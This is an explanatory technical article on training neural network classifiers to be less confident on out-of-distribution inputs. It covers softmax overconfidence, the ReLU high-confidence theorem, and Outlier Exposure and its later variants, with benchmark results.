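# Training neural networks to be uncertain on inputs unlike their training data

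## Why neural networks can be confident about inputs unlike their training data

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. For each new input, it gives every class a probability, and these probabilities add up to one, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these". A network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object will still divide its probability among those ten when the input is a page of text or random static, and it often gives most of the probability to a single class. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different source are called out-of-distribution (OOD). High confidence on OOD inputs is a well-documented fault of neural networks, and since about 2017 researchers have tried many ways to reduce it through training. Some methods change the network's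 architecture, while others add a second training objective, called an auxiliary loss, or use a regularizer, which is a change to training that restrains the network without giving it a new task.

An input can be unlike the training data and still look ordinary. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem trained a network to recognise gender in photographs of people aged 18 to 59, then tested it on younger and older people. When the network was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times as likely to be wrong on the new age groups as on the familiar ones.

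### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ of the K classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

A network's confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest of the class probabilities that the softmax computes from the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. With two classes whose logits are $f_1$ and $f_2$, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-(f_1-f_2)})$, so a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Because the exponential grows quickly, modest differences between logits are enough for near-certainty, and the softmax rarely spreads probability evenly over the classes.

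Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training examples, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss on an example is 0.69 when $p_y$ is 50% and 0.01 when it is 99%, so training still pushes the network to be more confident on examples it already classifies correctly.

The training loss is an average over training examples only, so two networks that give the same outputs on every training image have the same loss, even if they disagree everywhere else. Li and Hoiem's simple explanation of confident errors is that the loss constrains the probability of a label given an input, but leaves that probability unregulated where the training data contain almost no inputs. The network's output there depends on its architecture and on the path that training happened to take. The usual check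 on held-out test data cannot expose the problem, because those data come from the same source as the training data.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input, kinds of uncertainty

A *semantic shift* introduces a new kind of object that has no correct label among the known classes, while a *covariate shift* presents a known class in a new style or condition. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two separate axes. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has never learned that category, while night-time driving is a covariate shift because the categories are familiar, though performance will probably be worse. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the usual formal definition of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. Usage varies, and *Out-of-Distribution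 Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also counts a change in the definition of a label as a semantic shift.

A network should behave differently under the two kinds of shift, because every confident answer is wrong under semantic shift, whereas under covariate shift a right answer exists and the best network would give it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for OOD detection, therefore classify a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution, because it still shows a dog. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree that semantic shift is the field's main target, except in high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps refuse any input that departs from its training data.

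OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 other classes) and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD data. The far-OOD data are handwritten digits from MNIST, house numbers from SVHN, textures and scenes. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, near-OOD datasets have only a semantic shift, and far-OOD datasets also have an obvious covariate shift. That rule was hard to apply to ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that similarity of meaning no longer separates near from far. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted ImageNet's OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, so the "near" label there partly reflects how hard a dataset is to detect.

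Uncertainty comes in two kinds, which *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates with a network trained on handwritten digits. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, as when a scrawl is halfway between a 1 and a 7. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when the network is shown a picture of a shirt after training only on digits. Training with cross-entropy teaches the network aleatoric uncertainty, because ambiguous digits appear in the training set with different labels, but the set has no examples from which the network could learn epistemic uncertainty. A softmax output of 50% for each of two classes looks the same whichever kind of uncertainty is present.

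### The baseline and its yardsticks

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that softmax confidence can still help detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs despite these problems. Their method computes a trained classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) for an input and flags the input if the MSP is below a threshold. This method is post-hoc, meaning it needs no retraining, and it became the standard baseline for later work.

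They scored it mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input (here the OOD score is the confidence with its sign reversed). A perfect detector reaches 100% and chance is 50%. Some of their results:

| Training data | OOD inputs | Mean confidence on OOD inputs | AUROC |
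|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST digits | Letters in various typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 65% | 75% |
| Newspaper text (word tagging) | Weblog text | 93% | 61% |

In the first row, a digit classifier was on average 91% confident about pure noise, so its confidence was badly wrong as a probability of being right. It was still quite informative as a ranking, because real digits usually got higher values than noise, giving an AUROC of 90%. The ranking is weaker in the last two rows, where the held-out newsgroup subjects resemble the ones in training, and Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the weblogs as atypically close to the newspaper text.

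AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system has to pick one. FPR95 is the error rate on one group of inputs at the strict threshold that catches 95% of the other group, the positives. Papers differ on which group they treat as the positives. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses OOD inputs, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues do the same. The survey by Yang and colleagues treats normal inputs as the positives when it describes anomaly detection. Under that convention, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

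For the same detector, changing whether ID or OOD inputs count as positive leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95 a great deal. Suppose 90% of OOD inputs get lower confidence than every ID input, and the other 10% have the same spread of confidence as ID inputs. AUROC is 95% either way. If OOD inputs are positive, catching 95% of them requires a threshold at the median ID confidence, which wrongly flags half of all ID inputs, so FPR95 is 50%. If ID inputs are positive, accepting 95% of them also accepts 95% of the overlapping 10% of OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 9.5%. FPR95 figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers treat the same group as positive.

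### Why ReLU networks grow more confident with distance

The cross-entropy argument explains why a network may be confident far from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, the most common family, are confident in almost every direction once the input is far enough from the data.

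A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any input, some of these units are on and others are off, and while that pattern stays fixed, the whole network is one linear function plus a constant. A finite network has finitely many patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions (polytopes), with one such function on each.

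Now take any input x and scale it up, moving along the ray αx as α grows. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never come back to it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must at some point enter a last region and stay there for good. In that region the logit of class k is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ pulls ahead of all the others, its lead grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a lead that grows without limit into a confidence that tends to 1. The one condition is that no region gives two classes identical vectors $v_k$. Ties between slopes then occur only for a negligible set of directions, which is why the theorem covers almost every ray and not all of them. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would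 break the condition.

Confidence can rise quickly with distance from the origin. Suppose the gap between a two-class network's logits is r/2, where r is the input's distance from the origin. At r = 2, the gap is 1 and confidence is 73%. At r = 20, the gap is 10 and confidence is 99.995%, even if no training example came near that point.

Adjusting the output after training does not remove the effect. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all logits by a constant T. With T = 10, the same network reaches 99.995% confidence at r = 200 instead of r = 20, and the limit is still 1. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs also fails, because the network has high confidence on these inputs. The result depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored points, tend towards equal probabilities for all classes.

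The theorem requires scaling the input without bound, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues tested how much this restriction limits overconfidence. They scaled up random noise images, each until an ordinarily trained network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and only 1.5 for an MNIST network. Most of the scaled inputs had pixel values outside the valid range, so the researchers then projected them back into that range. The CIFAR-10 network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the projected images.

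So the box contains many valid images on which the network is confidently wrong, but they are odd images. At a factor of 8.1, about seven in eight colour values end up at their maximum. The same kind of network did better on real photographs, with a mean confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100. Confidence was lower on the two out-of-distribution datasets, as Hendrycks and Gimpel would predict, but still far above the 10% per class that an even spread would give. Because correcting the output could not fix the problem in general, Hein and colleagues trained networks on noise images, using two methods named CEDA and ACET.

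### Why confidence often falls instead

Pearce and colleagues argue that the plot usually used to illustrate the theorem, which shows two clusters of points in two dimensions with confidence rising towards the edges, is misleading. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an outlier is to scale up a training example, which is what raises a ReLU network's confidence. In images, text and audio, the range of the input is limited, and an unfamiliar input is typically a different pattern with values of ordinary size. A two-dimensional problem also gives the network hardly any features to extract, whereas a deep image network filters its input for the features that separate its classes, and an unfamiliar image tends to contain few of them.

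Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, turned this into a general claim about where predictions go. As inputs move away from the training data, the outputs often drift towards one constant, and that constant is close to what they call the optimal constant solution (OCS): the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input altogether,

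$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the optimal constant solution (OCS) gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training labels. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%, which is the least confident output possible.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports experiments on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The experiments compared each network's predictions with the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single prediction that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored. To measure how far each test set had shifted from the training data, a small separate model was trained to tell the two apart, and its success was scored from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1. The greater the shift, the closer the main network's predictions were to the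 OCS, across three loss functions and across both convolutional networks and transformers. Networks trained to predict a number together with its variance gave *larger* variances on shifted inputs, which matches the OCS and is evidence against the explanation that outputs simply shrink towards zero.

Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Training aligns the weight matrices with the few directions in which the features of training inputs mostly lie. Features of an OOD input fall partly outside those directions, so multiplying them by W yields a weaker signal, which weakens further with each layer. The biases do not depend on the input, so they stay at full strength and dominate near the output. When Kang and colleagues set the features at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases from there on to determine the output, it closely matched the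 OCS. They saw the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet.

They also give a theoretical argument for a simplified class of deep ReLU networks, in which training drives each weight matrix towards a single direction, so features outside that direction nearly vanish. This can coexist with the theorem of Hein and colleagues because the analysis covers only inputs of length at most 1, where an unfamiliar direction gives a weak signal. Beyond that length, an input's magnitude can make up for the weak signal. The networks in the main result have no biases, so doubling an input doubles the output, and scaling an input up without bound would still bring confidence near 1 in almost every direction.

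Which result applies depends on how an input differs from the training data. The ReLU theorem applies to inputs of unbounded size, such as sensor readings without a fixed range. The drift towards a constant applies to complex, bounded inputs that become unfamiliar through blur, a new artistic style or a new subtype of a known class. Predictions tend to drift this way when averaged over whole datasets, but Kang and colleagues report exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to mislead the network, produced stronger features than normal digits and moved predictions away from the OCS. A network that estimates age from faces drifted as expected under blur, but it predicted higher and higher ages under speckled "impulse" noise, perhaps because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

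The experiments study covariate shift, where the known classes still apply, so they do not directly test new kinds of object. For the one text dataset, Kang and colleagues kept only the OOD reviews that the network misclassified, which favours their hypothesis because misclassified inputs tend to get lower confidence anyway. The OCS also has low confidence only when the training labels are spread fairly evenly across the classes. If 95% of the scans in a training set are healthy, a network whose predictions move towards the OCS moves towards 95% confidence in "healthy".

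Pearce and colleagues tried to measure why softmax confidence still fails on images from unrelated datasets. They trained networks on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data. Softmax uncertainty reached a mean AUROC of 88.4%, 11.6 points short of perfect. They attribute 4.2 of those points to OOD inputs that land in high-confidence regions, together with ambiguous training images that blur the comparison. They attribute the other 7.4 to *feature overlap*, in which an OOD image and a training image arrive at the same place in the last hidden layer, so no score computed from that layer can separate them. Overlap accounted for 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 but only 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the first cause accounted for 9.7. The split depends on a statistical model of the last layer, and any flaw in that model counts as overlap. If the estimate is roughly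 right, though, much of the problem lies in what the network has learned to represent, and only a change in training can address it.

### What low confidence is for

Low confidence is useful if it changes what a system does. The system can abstain, as in Yang and colleagues' example of a food classifier that should reject a selfie instead of naming a dish. It can defer to a person, as when a car hands control to its driver or a diagnostic system refers a scan to a doctor. It can also switch to a more conservative fallback policy, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention alongside human review.

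Kang and colleagues show how the drift towards a constant can by itself make a system cautious. They set a task on CIFAR-10 in which a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. One network learned to predict the reward of each option, and the system chose the option with the highest predicted reward. Averaged over the training data, naming any one class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the system abstains when the network falls back on its constant. A standard classifier doesn't default to abstaining, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data. On four datasets, the two earned similar rewards on ID inputs, and the reward predictor earned more than the classifier as the shift grew.

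The comparison was uneven because the standard classifier had no confidence threshold and could not abstain. Kang and colleagues also ran a classifier with a threshold, tuned with access to the OOD data, as an upper bound on the achievable reward. The reward predictor came fairly close to that bound without access to those data.

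## Training on a collection of real outliers (Outlier Exposure)

Cross-entropy training does not constrain a network's output in regions of input space that contain almost no training data. The most direct remedy is to add training examples there. Outlier Exposure (OE) trains a network on its labelled examples and on a large collection of auxiliary outliers, which are examples from outside the task, using a second loss to lower its confidence on the outliers. Nobody can collect every kind of input that a deployed system will meet, so the method depends on low confidence learned on one collection carrying over to other unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced OE in 2018 and tested it on out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets that they had kept out of training.

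### The loss

For a classifier with K classes, the network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[H(\mathcal{U}; p(x'))\right], \qquad H(\mathcal{U};p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on ID examples. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, which gives every class probability 1/K, and the network's prediction on an outlier $x'$. λ sets the weight of the second term.

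Suppose K = 10 and the network gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The outlier loss is −(log 0.91 + 9 log 0.01)/10, or about 4.15. The minimum loss is log 10, about 2.30, which occurs when the network gives each class a probability of 0.1. Almost all of the 4.15 comes from the nine small probabilities, because the logarithm falls steeply near zero.

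Written in terms of the logits, the outlier loss is $\log\sum_j e^{f_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k$, so its gradient on each logit is simple:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial f_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

In the example, the gradient is 0.81 for the leading class and −0.09 for each of the others. A training step therefore lowers the leading logit and raises the other nine, and the gradient reaches zero when every class has probability 1/K. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy has the same form, but with 1/K replaced by 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. OE thus amounts to adding training examples whose label is spread evenly over all the classes.

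Networks' predictions tend to drift towards a constant answer on shifted inputs. When classes are equally common, that answer is the uniform distribution, which OE trains for directly. For unequal classes, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest the class frequencies as a possible target, although the uniform distribution worked well enough on their data. But when one class dominates, the class frequencies are a confident prediction, so they are an awkward target for a detector that relies on confidence.

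### The original experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers and then fine-tuned copies of them with OE. They trained the CIFAR networks for 100 passes through the training data, then fine-tuned the copies for 10 more with outliers. The outliers for the CIFAR and SVHN classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. For Tiny ImageNet and Places365 (photographs of scenes), they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, after removing the images in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. For text classifiers, they used sentences from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

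"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" sets λ, the weight on the outlier loss, to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. It chose these values using artificial outliers, such as noise, averages of two training images, and images cut into 16 shuffled patches, then used the same settings for every test dataset. Some earlier methods were tuned separately for each kind of OOD input, which requires knowledge that a deployed system would not have.

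The results below are for the MSP detector, averaged over eight to ten OOD datasets. False alarms are the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs (FPR95), or 90% for the three text datasets at the bottom.

| Training data | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, OE | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
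| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (messages by subject) | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (types of question) | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (film reviews) | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The improvement is large everywhere, and some of it extends to kinds of outliers not used in training. The SVHN classifier was trained with only natural photographs as outliers, yet its false alarm rate on icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

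The averages also include noise and computer-generated blobs, and they don't show that the method failed in two tests on near-OOD data. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the false-alarm rate fell from 54.3% to 12.1% when the OOD inputs were Gaussian noise, but only from 64.9% to 62.1% when they were CIFAR-10 photographs. For the Places365 classifier, the rate did not improve (87.3% before, 87.5% after) when the OOD inputs came from 69 kinds of scene missing from its training set.

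OE did help on other near-OOD tests. The CIFAR-10 classifier's false-alarm rate against CIFAR-100 fell from 43.5% to 28.0%. For Tiny ImageNet, the rate against 800 other ImageNet classes fell from 67.3% to 11.6%, though the training outliers also came from ImageNet and were unusually similar to the test images. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR's images came from the same tiny-images collection as its training outliers, and the CIFAR-100 classifier still gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10.

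Fine-tuning with outliers reduced classification accuracy only slightly, raising the CIFAR-10 network's error rate from 5.16% to 5.27%. A network trained with outliers from the start did better, with an error rate of 4.26% and an FPR95 of 6.15%. Hendrycks and colleagues used fine-tuning in the main experiments because training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory.

Outlier Exposure also brought the networks' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. The team tested on equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs and counted every answer on an OOD input as wrong. The root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and from 14.7 to 8.2 for CIFAR-100, with temperature scaling applied in both cases.

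MSP discards some useful information from such a network, because it uses only the largest class probability, while OE shapes the whole prediction. Scoring inputs by $H(\mathcal{U};p)$ instead cut the average false-alarm rate from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but only from 9.5% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

Outlier Exposure also applies to models without classes. PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is, gave house numbers a higher probability than the CIFAR-10 photographs it had trained on, so its AUROC for detecting house numbers as outliers was 15.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it to give CIFAR-10 images a higher probability than outliers by a set margin, which raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

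### What makes a good outlier set

The variety of outliers matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), a score that depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Their test had one OOD input for every five ID inputs, so random guessing would score about 17%. AUPR was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes after that barely helped.

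More classes also meant more images, so that experiment alone does not separate the effect of variety from that of size. Two other results separate them better. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outlier set was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images but only ten classes. But a sample of 50,000 tiny images worked almost as well as the much larger set.

The outliers must also resemble the task's data closely enough that the network cannot spot them by some trivial sign. This was clearest with text, where classifiers trained without preprocessing could find easy cues and became weaker detectors. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered out low-quality sentences. For a language model that reads one character at a time, they also put the Wikipedia text into lower case and removed characters that never occur in the training text. If capital letters appear only in outliers, a model can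 reduce the outlier loss by looking for capitals, which does not help it detect a lower-case outlier. Training images with added noise also failed as outliers, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern.

Training on outliers close to the training data evidently isn't enough to detect every kind of OOD input. When the team gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network, detection improved on the hardest OOD inputs but got slightly worse on noise. The exact source of the outliers matters less. The film-review classifier reached an AUROC of 90.1% with books from Project Gutenberg, compared with 89.3% with Wikipedia.

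Researchers have since stopped using 80 Million Tiny Images because it contains biased and offensive pictures, as Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Tamang's team instead used a cleaned subset of 300,000 images that Hendrycks's team had prepared. Other groups chose different replacements, which makes OE results from different papers harder to compare.

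### What later versions repair

**Confidence on familiar inputs.** The OE loss has no term that keeps confidence on ID inputs at a sensible level. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added one. Their method, OECC, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1\left(A_{\text{tr}} - \bar{c}\right)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{x'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{1}{K} - p_k(x')\right|$$

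Here $A_{\text{tr}}$ is the network's training accuracy, measured before fine-tuning, and $\bar{c}$ is its average confidence on the training examples. A network that is right 95% of the time should be about 95% confident on average. The last term replaces the cross-entropy on outliers with the sum of the absolute differences between each probability and 1/K. For the prediction worked out earlier, that sum is 0.81 + 9 × 0.09 = 1.62.

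On the measure in the table above, OECC lowered false alarms from 9.5% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 28.9% on CIFAR-100. Some of this improvement may come from longer fine-tuning, since Papadopoulos and colleagues used 15 and 30 passes through the data, compared with 10 for the original OE networks.

Papadopoulos and colleagues' test of the separate terms is more informative. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training gave 75.7% accuracy. The new outlier term alone cut this to 71.3%. Adding the confidence term brought accuracy back up to 73.1%, but slightly increased false alarms, from 26.8% to 28.9%. On CIFAR-10, the confidence term improved both accuracy and detection. They call the remaining loss of accuracy insignificant, which is fair for the 0.8 points lost on CIFAR-10 but generous for the 2.6 points lost on CIFAR-100.

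Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a loss on probabilities ignores the logits' overall level. In 2020, Liu and colleagues proposed fine-tuning instead on an input's *energy*, $-\log\sum_k e^{f_k}$, where $f_k$ is the logit for class $k$. The energy is low when at least one logit is large. Their loss pushes the energy of training examples below one margin and the energy of outliers above another, and an example already on the right side of its margin adds no penalty.

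Two later comparisons disagree on whether energy fine-tuning beats plain OE. Both define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and the remaining FPR95 figures for variants by Wang's and Shen's teams follow that convention. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) found energy fine-tuning better on CIFAR-100, with an FPR95 of 36.3% against 43.1% for OE. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found it worse on both CIFAR-10 (18.2% against 13.8%) and ImageNet (66.9% against 61.9%). Wang's team had also found a small advantage for energy fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but they used tiny images as outliers there, while Shen's team used Tiny ImageNet.

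**The gap between outliers and familiar inputs.** An unknown species of warbler looks far more like the known warblers than a random web image does, and plain OE supplies nothing in between. MixOE (2023) fills the gap by blending an ID image with an outlier, pixel by pixel, and blending their labels in the same proportion r:

$$\tilde{x} = r\,x_{\text{in}} + (1-r)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = r\,y_{\text{in}} + (1-r)\,\mathcal{U}$$

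With ten classes, a blend that is 60% warbler has a target of 0.64 for the warbler and 0.04 for each of the other nine. Confidence should then fall gradually as an image moves away from the known classes.

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blended the logits of the two images instead of their pixels. They trained on birds, aircraft and butterflies, and held out some classes of each as OOD inputs. At the mixing setting used in the MixOE paper, logit blending did worse than MixOE on all three. On birds, its AUROC was 97.6%, compared with 99.3% for MixOE. One likely reason is that the network never trains on an intermediate image when only the outputs are averaged.

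The team then added a consistency term, which penalises any difference between the blended logits and the network's logits for the blended image. AUROC on birds rose to 99.8%. Adding the same term to ordinary MixOE also gave 99.8%, so the term probably contributed more to the result than the logit blending did. But it lowered MixOE's accuracy on birds from 84.9% to 79.6%. Shinohara and colleagues found that the term shrinks the logits overall and pushes those of outliers towards zero, which can make the differences between known classes less clear.

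**The mismatch between training and test outliers.** OE works on unseen outliers only as far as they share something with the collection used in training. Wang and colleagues put this into a bound. Let $R_{\text{in}}$ be the expected loss on ID inputs, $R_{\text{aux}}$ the expected loss on auxiliary outliers and α the weight on outliers. Under certain assumptions, the trained network's expected loss on ID inputs and real OOD inputs together is, with high probability, at most

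$$\min_w\left[R_{\text{in}}(w) + \alpha R_{\text{aux}}(w)\right] + \alpha L\, W(D_{\text{real}}, D_{\text{aux}}) + \text{sampling error}$$

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, and L limits how fast the outlier loss can change with the input. A larger Wasserstein distance weakens the guarantee but does not necessarily make detection worse. For example, the SVHN classifier successfully detected emojis despite a large gap.

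Their method, DAL, trains on the worst outliers within a radius ρ of the auxiliary ones, which replaces W in the bound with W − ρ, or with zero if ρ is larger. For each outlier, the algorithm takes the features from the network's last hidden layer and adds a tiny random change. It adjusts that change over ten steps to raise the outlier loss, with a penalty for moving far. It then trains the network on the altered features. A larger radius covers more unseen outliers but makes training harder. With a large radius and large steps, training could fail completely.

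DAL reduced FPR95 from 43.1% to 29.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell by 27 points for house numbers and 22 for iSUN, a set of scenes, but only 5 for Places365. On the near-OOD test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 29.4% to 25.5%, while AUROC rose only from 94.2% to 94.3%. So the worst-case search seems to help most when a person could easily tell the test images from the training data.

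**Features that overlap.** No post-hoc score can undo feature overlap between OOD and training images, so RecOE, the method of Shen and colleagues, trains the features themselves. It learns two small sets of directions in feature space, $U_{\text{in}}$ for ID inputs and $U_{\text{aux}}$ for outliers. Each feature vector z is scaled to length 1 and centred, and its reconstruction error is the part that a set of directions cannot express:

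$$E_j(z) = \lVert z - U_j U_j^{\top} z\rVert^2, \qquad j \in \{\text{in}, \text{aux}\}$$

One loss trains each set to reconstruct its own kind of input well. A second applies a penalty when the opposite set reconstructs an input too well, and a third keeps the two sets from sharing directions. Training updates the network's weights and the directions together. At test time the score is $E_{\text{aux}} - E_{\text{in}}$, and a low score marks the input as OOD.

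Shen and colleagues compared RecOE with other ways of training on outliers and with post-hoc detectors, including Mahalanobis++, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 52.2% | 90.6% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Mahalanobis++, ordinary training | 19.6% | 95.9% | 49.5% | 88.1% |
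| OE | 13.8% | 97.5% | 61.9% | 81.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 18.2% | 90.9% | 66.9% | 79.9% |
| MixOE | 13.6% | 97.5% | 70.1% | 78.9% |
| RecOE | 4.4% | 98.7% | 36.3% | 91.1% |

RecOE was ahead on both datasets, and its ImageNet accuracy was close to OE's (75.7% against 75.9%). On ImageNet, the older methods (OE, energy fine-tuning and MixOE) all did worse than Mahalanobis++, which used no outliers and ran on a network with only 68.7% accuracy.

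Most of RecOE's advantage over such post-hoc detectors depends on retraining the network. When Shen and colleagues froze the network and learned only the two sets of directions, FPR95 on ImageNet was 46.8% and AUROC was 88.2%, about the same as Mahalanobis++. This fits the view that overlapping features are a large part of the problem.

A harder test gave a mixed result. The ID data were 100 ImageNet classes and the outliers 800 other ImageNet classes, so the two came from the same source. RecOE had a better FPR95 than OE (63.6% against 69.2%) but a worse AUROC (80.8% against 85.8%). The two metrics can disagree because FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, while one minus the AUROC is the share of OOD inputs accepted, averaged over all levels of ID acceptance. That average was 19.2% for RecOE and 14.2% for OE, so RecOE must have accepted more OOD inputs at stricter thresholds, where a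 cautious system would operate. Shen and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend solely on a diverse outlier set, but the AUROC suggests that it depends on such a set more than plain OE does.

### The cost under covariate shift

Most of these experiments measure accuracy on ordinary test data, where OE usually lowers it only slightly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also measured accuracy on known classes in new conditions (covariate shift). They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch, one without OE and one with OE at a weight of 0.5. The outliers were TIN-597, a set of photographs that Zhang and colleagues use in their benchmark. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and noise, and on STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other datasets that contain the same kinds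 of object.

OE improved detection on most of the datasets with new kinds of object, but not on MNIST digits. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to how much digits differ from natural images. That can't be a sufficient reason, since Gaussian noise is not a natural image either, and OE helped Hendrycks's CIFAR-10 classifier detect it. The MNIST result still shows that OE's benefit does not always transfer to far-OOD data.

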